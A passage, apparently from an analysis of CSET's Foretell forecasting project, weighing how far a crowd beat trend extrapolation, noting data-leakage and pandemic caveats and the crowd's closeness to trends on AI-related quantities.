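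A win needs the same checks as a loss, however. CSET warns that the sample is small and that some questions stayed open into the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen some of the data. It checked earlier forecasts for the questions most at risk and found no material difference. The timing also matters because the pandemic had visibly disrupted many of these trends, and a projection from older data could not reflect that. The question about the share of software jobs that allowed remote work accounts for about a third of the crowd's total advantage, although the slope stays near 1.2 without it.

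The quantities most like AI progress stayed much closer to their trends. For AI publications, jobs requiring machine-learning skills and the revenue of large technology companies, the crowd's forecast matched the outcome almost exactly, but the trend projection was already within 0.4 of an interval width of the outcome. Foretell's crowd did best when something outside the data had visibly changed. Beating extrapolation on AI benchmarks would mean more if a crowd did it in an ordinary year, against a trend line fixed beforehand, and without having seen the next model's scores.
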